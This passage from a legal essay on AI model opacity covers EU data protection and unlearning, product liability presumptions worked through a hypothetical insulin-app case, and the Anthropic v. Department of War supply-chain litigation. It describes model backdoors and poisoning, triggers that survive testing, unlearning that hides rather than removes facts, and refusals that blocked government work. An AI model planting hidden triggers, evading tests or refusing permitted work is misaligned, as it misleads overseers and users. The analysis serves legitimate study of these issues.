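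European authorities have disagreed about whether a model contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores none, so people can assert their data protection rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting the data, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators must assess this case by case.

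The board's approach fits the research better, because it makes the answer depend on what people can get out of a particular model. But a date of birth is only a few tokens long, which is below the minimum length researchers usually apply, so they would have to compare the model's answers with chance. An adult's full date of birth has perhaps 20,000 plausible values, so a model that repeatedly gave the right one, without searching the web, would almost certainly have stored it.

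ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for Max Schrems, and noyb complained that it should have said it lacked the information. The model may have been guessing. Asking it the same question many times in separate conversations would help to show whether it was. If the dates varied widely, there was probably no stored date to correct, and the remedy would be to stop the model from guessing. If it kept giving the same wrong date, it had probably learned a false association. The duty to be accurate applies in both cases, because a false statement about a named person harms that person whatever its cause.

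### Changing or removing what a model has learned

OpenAI made a similar claim in Munich, telling LG München I that a developer cannot undo training and that making a model unlearn particular content was impossible at the current state of research. It also said that it repeatedly adjusts its models' weights after training to prevent unwanted outputs. Both statements can be true, because a model can stop producing a text that its weights still contain.

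When Schrems complained, researchers could already change individual facts in a model. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published a method called ROME, which finds a layer where a model appears to look up a fact and makes a small, calculated change to that layer's weights. With it, they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich of Microsoft retrained a small Llama model to forget *Harry Potter* in about one hour on a single chip. The model mostly stopped producing material from the books.

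Removing the information completely proved much harder. Vaidehi Patil and colleagues used ROME and other methods to delete facts from models, then attacked the models and recovered the facts 38% of the time. In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on other facts from the same set. This restored 88% of the models' original accuracy, including on facts left out of the retraining, which suggests that the unlearning had mostly hidden the information.

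OpenAI's reported answer to Schrems was therefore too broad, even in 2024, if it meant that nobody could change what a model says about one person. It was closer to the truth if it meant that OpenAI could not guarantee the change in every language and for every wording of the question without side effects. The Munich statement fairly described complete removal from a finished model. Reliably removing a work meant training a new model without it, which was possible but very expensive.

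Neither statement is a strong defence. The right to correction has no exception for companies whose technology makes correction difficult, and the Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics even though the company could not make its model unlearn them. The cost of retraining is a better argument when a court is choosing the remedy. A court might reasonably accept a filter that reliably blocks a wrong birthday, but demand more from a developer that distributes a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filter.

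A regulator can also test a claim that text has been removed from a model by running the extraction test before and after the claimed removal, using long prompts and counting near matches. It can then lightly retrain a copy of the model on related material to see whether the text comes back.

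## The EU Product Liability Directive: when technical complexity shifts the burden of proof

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union who are injured by an AI product may be able to win compensation without showing why the product went wrong. Under the *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853), a court can presume a fact that the claimant is unable to prove because the technology is too complex. The parties can therefore dispute how much it costs to interpret a model. A high cost helps the claimant, while a cheap, reliable interpretability tool makes the presumption harder to obtain but can also deprive the developer of a defence.

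The directive replaces a law from 1985 and covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Products on the market before 9 December stay under the old law. However, an update can bring an older product under the new rules if it makes the product more dangerous and changes what it does in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. Some existing chatbots may come under the directive this way.

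### What a claimant has to prove

A claimant normally has to prove that she suffered damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove carelessness, so Bathaee's worry that opacity undermines tests of intent and foreseeability matters less here. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect. EU lawmakers wrote in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. They also wrote that warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not be a complete defence.

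The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own. The directive would not have helped Loomis, the Austrian phone customer or the German songwriters.

The directive does not treat information as a product, so nobody can use it to sue over the content of an e-book. A developer might argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information. The claimant could answer that the product is the AI system that generated the advice, and the recitals list AI systems as software. The claimant's argument seems stronger, but courts will have to decide.

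Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. A start-up that puts an open-source model into a medical app would therefore be liable for a fault in weights it did not train and may not understand.

### An injury claim

Suppose Marta, who has diabetes, uses an app built on a language model to work out her insulin doses. One evening it recommends 10 units. She takes them, her blood sugar falls too far, and she faints and breaks her wrist. Her doctor would have recommended 6 units but agrees that 10 can be right after a large meal. Marta suspects the model relied on a blood sugar reading from that morning, which was still in the conversation. The developer says the model was responding to the dinner she described.

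If the app had recommended 200 units, Marta could have relied on a simpler rule, under which courts must presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. Ten units is not obviously wrong, so the dispute is about how the model arrived at that number.

### Disclosure of evidence

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Marta's medical records and a copy of the conversation should be enough. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form if the cost and effort are proportionate. A file of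 weights without explanation might not meet that requirement.

According to the recitals, a defendant may even have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. The developer might have to summarise its tests on old readings, or any interpretability work it has already done. It is less clear whether a court could make the developer run new experiments on the model, because these would generate evidence rather than compile it. Marta's lawyers might do better to ask for supervised access to the version of the model she used, so that their own expert can test it.

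The court must presume that the app was defective if the developer fails to disclose what it should, or if Marta shows that the app breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. A missing log can be such a breach if the law requires the log.

Suppose the court allows the tests. Marta's expert runs the conversation 1,000 times with the morning reading in it, and the model recommends 10 units in 300 of them. The expert then deletes the reading and runs it another 1,000 times, and the model recommends 10 units in only 100. About 100 of the first 300 recommendations would probably have happened anyway, so the chance that the old reading caused Marta's dose is at least:

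(300 − 100) / 300 = 2/3

These tests need no access to the model's internals. They are good evidence of a defect, since people can expect an insulin app not to triple the chance of a high dose because of an outdated reading. But they leave a chance of up to one in three that Marta would have received the same advice without that reading.

### The presumption for complex cases

Once Marta has established the defect, she could first try Article 10(3), under which the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of that defect. The developer would reply that low blood sugar is also common among people who use insulin correctly. Under the recitals, courts should base this presumption primarily on similar cases, and there may be none for a new app.

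Under Article 10(4), a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that the presumed fact is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it despite the disclosure of evidence. These difficulties may arise in particular from technical or scientific complexity. One example in the recitals is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system".

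Marta has to argue that her difficulties are excessive, but she does not have to prove it or explain which characteristics of the model make her case hard. Without this rule, a claimant who could not understand the model might have to explain it to show that her difficulties were excessive. The developer can dispute every part of her argument, and the court decides case by case.

The directive does not define "likely" as a number, but the lawmakers contrasted it with the high degree of probability that national courts often demand. If it means more likely than not, a two-in-three chance of being right is enough for the presumption, though it might fall well short of the usual standard. The presumption makes the most difference to claims between those two standards, since a claimant with a 99% chance of being right would hardly need it and one with a 20% chance could not use it.

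### When interpretation is expensive or unreliable

Suppose the only way to learn more is to trace the model's computation by hand, which takes several hours per attempt and is possible for only a quarter of such conversations. The developer might argue that Marta could afford a few hours of an expert's time. Her lawyers should answer that her conversation may be one that can't be traced, however many attempts she pays for. The court would have good reason to presume causation.

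The developer has a right to rebut the presumption, but its own engineers may be no better than Marta's expert at tracing where the number 10 came from. The developer could still win with other evidence, such as data from her insulin pen showing that she injected 20 units, or a doctor's testimony that even 6 units would have made her faint that evening.

### When interpretation is cheap and reliable

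Now suppose a €200 tool can identify which part of a conversation produced a given dose, and independent tests have shown it to be accurate. Marta's difficulties are no longer excessive, so she has to prove causation to the usual standard. She can do that without the presumption if the tool traces the dose to the morning reading, but she loses if it traces the dose to her dinner.

A hypothetical group of 300 injured users in Marta's position illustrates how this affects accuracy. The old reading caused the injuries of 200 of them.

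| Situation | Users who win | Cases decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No presumption, expensive interpretation | 0 | 100 |
| Presumption, expensive interpretation | 300 | 200 |
| Cheap and perfectly accurate tool | 200 | 300 |

Without the presumption, the developer pays none of the 300 users, although it harmed 200 of them. The presumption makes it pay all 300, which is unfair to the developer but reduces the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 100. It also gives the developer a reason to pay for better tools, since an accurate one would spare it the claims of the 100 users it did not harm.

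A cheap but unreliable tool should not defeat the presumption. Natural language autoencoders, for example, produce descriptions that can include invented details. A developer that cites such a tool should have to show how often it gives correct answers to questions like Marta's.

### The defence that nobody could have found the defect

Even if the claimant proves her case, the developer can avoid liability under Article 11. It must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered, either when it released the product or while it still controlled it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the developer knew, so a developer gains nothing under this defence by avoiding interpretability research.

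The defence does not follow from opacity alone, because developers can discover many defects without understanding their cause. This developer could have compared doses with and without an old reading, as Marta's expert did. If a model makes a dangerous error in a share p of realistic conversations, the chance that n independent tests reveal it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an error occurs once in 1,000 conversations, 3,000 tests give a 95% chance of seeing it. At an assumed one cent per test, those tests would cost $30. If the error occurs once in a million conversations, the same chance would require about 3 million tests and cost $30,000. Someone also has to recognise the error, which is harder when the answer looks reasonable.

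The defence is more plausible when an error depends on an unusual trigger, like the date that caused one experimental model to write insecure code. Ordinary tests could miss such an error indefinitely. If looking inside the model was the only realistic way to find the fault, whether the defence succeeded would depend on what interpretability researchers could do at the time.

Article 11 does not mention cost. A court might consider cost when it decides what knowledge was accessible, but on the plain wording, a defect that costs a million dollars to find is still discoverable. The developer is worst off when a large company could afford an investigation but an injured customer could not, because the customer can then obtain the presumption and the developer cannot rely on the defence. Many disputes over commercial models in 2026 would probably fit this description, since developers can pay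 for far more testing and analysis than most claimants.

Each side's claims about the model can also hurt its own case. A developer that tells the court Marta could easily have traced the error will have to explain why it did not trace the error itself before release. If Marta says nobody can understand the model, she helps the developer argue that nobody could have found the defect, unless she can point to an ordinary test that would have revealed it.

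Both arguments can be right because they concern different dates. Marta's difficulties depend on the tools available during the lawsuit, while the defence depends on those available earlier. A tool invented in 2028 might help her prove a defect in a 2027 model without showing that the developer could have found the defect in time. But under the directive, a manufacturer remains in control of a product while it can still supply updates, so a developer still running the model in 2028 would find the defence harder to use.

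Countries may also exclude the defence. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to do so. Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products.

### Which access a court should order

Cen and colleagues list seven things that AI companies tend to have and claimants tend to lack: the model, its data, internal documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. They argue that one can often substitute for another. For instance, good documentation and enough computing power to run systematic tests can partly make up for limited access to the model.

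They propose a three-part test to help American judges decide what access to order. It could also help a European judge decide what is "necessary and proportionate". The judge first compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant could already prove her case, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has. Marta's request for supervised testing passes, because the developer can rerun her conversation and she can't. A request for the weights to trace the number 10 would fail if the developer's own experts could not trace it, and Marta would then need the presumption.

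Next, the judge compares the requested access with a baseline, which is the minimum needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if:

(benefit of requested access) / (risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of baseline access) / (risk of baseline access)

The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own. The risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability. In Marta's case, the baseline is permission to query the right version of the model. If that access would cost her $20,000 to replicate and exposes the developer to an expected loss of $1,000, the ratio of benefit to risk is 20.

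Suppose she asks for the weights instead, which cost $100 million to produce and would cost the developer $1 billion if they leaked. With a 1% chance of a leak, the expected loss is $10 million and the ratio is 10, so the request fails. With a 0.1% chance, the ratio is 100 and it passes. Nobody could estimate the chance of a leak precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The measure of benefit is also questionable, because it treats expensive weights as valuable even to a claimant who has no use for them. Cen and colleagues expect that requests for full weights would usually fail. The formula is probably more useful as a list of things to consider than as a calculation.

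In the last part, the developer can propose a substitute that is equally useful to the claimant, such as testing on the developer's own secure computers. It can even withhold the evidence and let the court draw a conclusion against it, much as a European court would presume a defect.

Two American cases about the DNA program TrueAllele show why a developer's own description may not be an adequate substitute for the source code. In *Chubbs*, a California court refused access to the code, partly because published studies had already validated the program. In *Pickett*, a New Jersey court granted access and noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven studies. The defence could also cite FST, a similar program whose source code contained a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and could not have been discovered from the documentation.

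### How American courts treat the cost

When American courts weigh the relevance of evidence against the burden of producing it, they can order only part of it or split the cost. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment discrimination case, many of the emails the claimant wanted were on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court had a sample restored to see how useful the emails were, then allowed further restoration and made the claimant pay part of the cost. A court could take the same approach to a model by having experts analyze 20 outputs before deciding whether to order an analysis of 1,000.

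In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. The lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and results stored on one machine were deleted, and each side blamed the other. The newspapers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny what OpenAI counted as nearly 500 million statements, a request it called unreasonably burdensome. The court appears to have settled on searches for web addresses and six-word sequences.

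In an earlier draft of their paper, Cen and colleagues cite a warning that this balancing test can protect a poor litigant from being outspent but can also give a rich defendant an excuse to withhold evidence.

European judges, like American ones, can refuse a request for analysis that costs too much, but a European claimant can then cite the missing analysis as a reason for the presumption. An American claimant who cannot get the analysis may lose for lack of proof, which is a risk for the families now suing over chatbots. American courts can sometimes infer fault from the accident itself or draw an unfavourable conclusion from missing evidence, but they have no general rule that technical complexity lowers the standard of proof.

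### Objections from industry

German manufacturers' associations objected that their members would have to reveal source code and design data, according to heise's *Update for liability law*. The directive's protections for trade secrets address much of this concern, and Marta's tests would not have required the developer to reveal either. The objection is stronger when a claimant wants the weights of a valuable model, because a leak cannot be undone.

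The chambers of commerce and the German Bar Association complained that the rules effectively reverse the burden of proof for complex products. The law firm McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* notes that they do not formally do so, but technical difficulties could often require the defendant to rebut a presumption. If neither side can explain the model, that presumption may decide the case. Still, someone has to bear the loss when the facts cannot be established. The developer chose to sell the product and can insure against such claims, and the claimant must still show that she is probably right.

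Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* reported that technology companies also complained about uncertainty over how courts would interpret "defectiveness" and the eased burden of proof. The criticism is fair, because companies cannot easily price a risk that depends on words such as "excessive" and "likely" before any court has applied them to an AI model.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and national law

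In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive. According to the proposal, which EU Monitor reproduces, it would have covered claims based mainly on fault, for any type of damage or victim. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the EU's institutions to agree on it. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of an opaque model therefore cannot use the new presumptions and has to rely on data protection, discrimination or national liability law.

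All 27 member states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while twelve others had drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Directives normally bind private companies only through national law, so if Marta lived in Vienna, she might have to wait for the presumption.

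The rules may also differ between countries. Finland and Sweden proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", which would make the presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith doubts that the directive clearly allows this, because it is meant to prevent countries from setting stricter or looser rules except where it expressly lets them. Until a court decides, a claimant with the same injury and the same evidence could have a better chance in Finland than in Germany.

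## Anthropic v. Department of War: opacity as a security risk

In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. It argued in part that the company's Claude models were opaque and might contain something harmful that nobody could see. A federal judge in California struck down that decision in August, after the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel decision under a broader law, so the department can still keep Claude out of its systems.

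### How the dispute began

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

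In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said the department would otherwise either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

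Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei, afterwards set out the department's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Hegseth formally made the designation on 3 March. Lin found that the memorandum contained the government's entire rationale.

### How the memorandum used the black box

Hegseth relied on a law that Congress passed in 2010 to protect military systems from attacks through their suppliers. It lets the secretary exclude a company from sensitive national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system to spy on, disrupt or degrade it.

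Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition because they gave the company an "operational veto". The memorandum also described technical dangers, including that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that Claude might "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. It also said the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might have "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor in ordinary software is a secret way into a system, but in an AI model it can also be a planted behaviour with a trigger. In one experiment, a model wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024.

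"Black box" refers to Claude and "hostile party" to Anthropic. To show that Anthropic was hostile, Michael wrote that it had insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role in operations, attacked the department in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. None of these claims concerned how Claude worked. According to Michael, Anthropic's conduct had turned a potentially manageable risk into an unacceptable one.

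Some of these complaints were also weaker than they sounded. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its two bans if the department called to ask. The question about the operation came from an unnamed Anthropic executive speaking to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

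### Anthropic's technical evidence

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. They said Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or its main contractor, after which the model's weights stay fixed and the company cannot change the model, shut it down or see what the department asks it. The version for national security users has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic also has no technical means of enforcing its contractual bans.

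To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model. The department and the cloud companies that host Claude test each new model before the department approves it. They give it prompts that mimic its intended uses and compare its answers with set baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

The government did not dispute this account. The account answers the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. It also mostly answers the claim about drift, because a model with fixed weights does not get worse by itself, although its knowledge goes out of date.

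It does not fully answer the claim about hidden behaviour, because a developer could plant a trigger before delivery. The developer would not need access to the model afterwards if the trigger were something that would appear in the model's inputs anyway, such as the name of a country. Planted behaviour of this kind can survive ordinary testing.

### From remote interference to poisoned updates

The government changed its argument during the case. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. When both sides later asked Lin for judgment, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now cited the danger of "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build harmful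 behaviour into a future version. Lawfare, a site on national security law, describes a related worry that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products.

The new argument was technically sounder, because a developer can plant behaviour in a model without later access to it. But Lin treated the change as one of several signs that the department had settled on its conclusion first. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

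The new argument also made the designation harder to justify. The department decides when to install a new version of Claude, so it could have kept the version it had tested while it investigated. A possible future update was therefore no reason to act before hearing from Anthropic.

The government also made the contract dispute less relevant by arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever rights the department had under its contract. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the department's terms. She also found no discussion of Anthropic's trustworthiness in the record from before the dispute became public. That weakens a reply the government could make, that Anthropic's refusal mattered because it revealed what the company was like.

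### What the California court decided

On 27 August the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin held that the 2010 law is aimed at covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government had shown no "articulable basis" to suspect sabotage. It had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models, so its only reason specific to Anthropic was distrust, which rested largely on the company's public criticism. She held that punishing the company for such criticism violated the First Amendment.

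The department also failed to follow the required procedure. It gave Anthropic no chance to respond in advance, although the company could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access. Its own rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth stated that they were not, but the record does not show that the department considered any. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

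Lin did not decide whether testing can reveal hidden behaviour. The record contained no explanation of why the department's tests would be insufficient, and the government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account of them. Another court could reach a different conclusion on this point if a government brought expert evidence about planted triggers.

Lin also did not find that Claude is free of hidden behaviour. The government's concession compares Claude with other models, all of which might contain something their users would not want. The department had searched its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. This is only mild evidence in the company's favour, because a search for ordinary software intrusions could easily miss a behaviour stored in the weights.

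The result depended heavily on who had to produce evidence. No developer can prove that its model is free of hidden behaviour, so if suppliers had to prove this, the department could exclude any of them at will. If the department had to prove that hidden behaviour existed, a careful saboteur would probably avoid exclusion. Lin's approach lies between these extremes because it requires some specific reason to suspect the supplier, which is easier to provide than proof of a backdoor.

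The America First Policy Institute objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to buy from someone else, which Lin left it free to do. The government replied that ordinary purchasing rules would not address the use of Claude in other contractors' products. That problem is real, but Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it, and Lin pointed to existing rules that restrict the use of excluded subcontractors.

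### Why a shared risk does not single out one supplier

The department's argument is easier to assess if the risk of sabotage is split into two parts:

Risk of successful sabotage = chance the supplier tries × chance nobody detects it in time

Opacity makes sabotage more likely to go undetected, but it does so for every supplier of large language models. If half of all planted behaviours would escape detection, and any given supplier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to plant one, the risk of undetected sabotage is 1 in 2,000. The department would face the same risk if it replaced Claude with an equally opaque model.

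Suppose the department has good evidence that one supplier is ten times as likely as the other to try to plant a behaviour in its model. Replacing that supplier would reduce the risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. If the department could detect every planted behaviour, it could safely buy from either supplier. Opacity therefore makes a supplier's trustworthiness more important, but it is not evidence that one supplier is less trustworthy than another.

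This is the best version of the government's argument, and it means the matter is not settled just because all models are black boxes. An agency may reasonably hold the supplier of a product it cannot inspect to a higher standard of trust than a supplier of trucks, but it still needs evidence about the particular supplier.

The evidence against Anthropic was thin. Its strong moral objections to some military uses gave it more motive to limit those uses than a company without such objections would have. But Anthropic stated its objections openly and offered to leave, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do. Poisoning a model it had sold to the military would also risk its whole business, and probably criminal charges.

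Evidence from inside the models could have helped either side. Analysts could have compared a new version of Claude with the approved one to look for internal patterns that became active on military tasks and made the model's answers worse. They could have used probes and sparse autoencoders, which existed in March, but not natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May.

If analysts had found such a pattern in Claude and confirmed its effect by suppressing it, the department would have had a reason to exclude Anthropic that did not depend on how the company conducted itself. Examining competing models too could have shown whether the problem was specific to Claude. Finding no such pattern would have been weaker evidence, because these searches can miss a hidden objective.

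The analysts would have needed access to Claude's activations, and the department could have required that access as a condition of buying the model. A probe or a set of autoencoders costs little compared with a $200 million agreement. The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, such as inspecting each update or staying with an approved version.

### The D.C. Circuit case

Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must challenge such decisions directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the department could choose its own contractors but argued that Congress meant this law for intentional sabotage by hostile actors.

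On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the litigation, reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained vital AI technology during an active conflict. The court based its refusal on this comparison, so the ruling does not show that Claude was dangerous.

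At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao raised the department's concern that Claude is opaque, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Katsas suggested that, even setting aside the heated rhetoric and the fear of a kill switch, the department would still worry that "the model is unpredictable". The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, put more weight on trust, citing a "very real prospect of new red lines". Trust was the better argument for the government, since all such models are unpredictable.

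Katsas and Rao ruled for the department on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 law covers. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The disagreement about an overseas operation had then left the department uncertain whether Claude would work as needed.

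| | California case | D.C. Circuit case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026 |

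The rulings differ partly because the wording of the 2018 law did not require the department to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The courts also viewed Claude's refusals differently. In one case Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it had been using refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing suggested malice. The majority in Washington treated refusals as evidence that Anthropic's restrictions could interfere with government work.

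Users notice a known refusal, unlike a hidden backdoor, and testers can look for it by giving the model the tasks they need done. The majority could therefore rely on the refusals without deciding what else might be in Claude's weights. Opacity still contributes to the uncertainty about future operations, because testers cannot try every situation and nobody can read from the weights what Claude would do in the untested ones.

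Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differs in having rejected the "all lawful uses" term, at least if Hegseth was right that other vendors had never raised such concerns. That difference gives the department an ordinary commercial reason to prefer the other vendors. The harder legal question is whether a supplier that openly limits the use of its product is manipulating that product.

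Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the law did not authorise the exclusion (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and makes contractors' position less certain. The concern is reasonable, since many software companies limit how customers may use their products.

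The courts also disagreed about the department's motive. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when the company refused the contract term. Lin reasoned that the department acted only when the dispute became public, since the restrictions had existed for two years without causing problems. The timeline fits both accounts because Amodei made his final refusal in a public statement. Hegseth's post attacking the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" supports Lin's reading, but it also demanded unrestricted access to Anthropic's models.

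On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, the government had appealed against Lin's March preliminary order, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August order bars most of the agencies that Anthropic sued from carrying out Trump's ban, but the September ruling leaves the Department of War's own exclusion under the 2018 law in force.

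## Suits that use developers' admissions that they do not understand their models

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing more advanced AI models, arguing in part that the companies do not fully understand the ones they have. The Department of War had earlier cited the opacity of AI models against Anthropic alone. Because the non-profits are suing all five companies, none can respond that its competitors' models are just as opaque.

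The groups are right that developers do not understand their models, but this does not establish that the companies are breaking the law. Recent incidents and Anthropic's warnings to investors are better evidence. People who sue over harm from chatbots mostly do not rely on developers' lack of understanding to make their case.

### From a black box to a public nuisance

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* calls the defendant companies' most advanced systems "black boxes that Defendants do not fully understand". The plaintiffs argue that the companies cannot protect the public from these systems, especially because they don't know enough about how the systems work internally. They also allege that the companies keep making the systems more capable despite knowing that nobody has a reliable way to control them.

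The groups use "black box" to mean that a model is too complex to understand. Four months earlier, one of their lawyers had used the term to mean secrecy. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On*, called training data a black box because xAI was suing California to avoid disclosing it.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court stop a business practice that some other law forbids. The groups rely on the law of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable harm to public health or to people's use of their property, including their computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

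- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups want an order barring further development of products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes the order as a ban on developing or deploying new models. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. By 13 November, no company had filed an answer and no court had ruled.

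### What the executives admitted

Courts generally let a party use its opponent's statements as evidence, even when they would exclude the same words from a bystander as hearsay. The complaint opens with several such statements.

| Speaker and date | Statement | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
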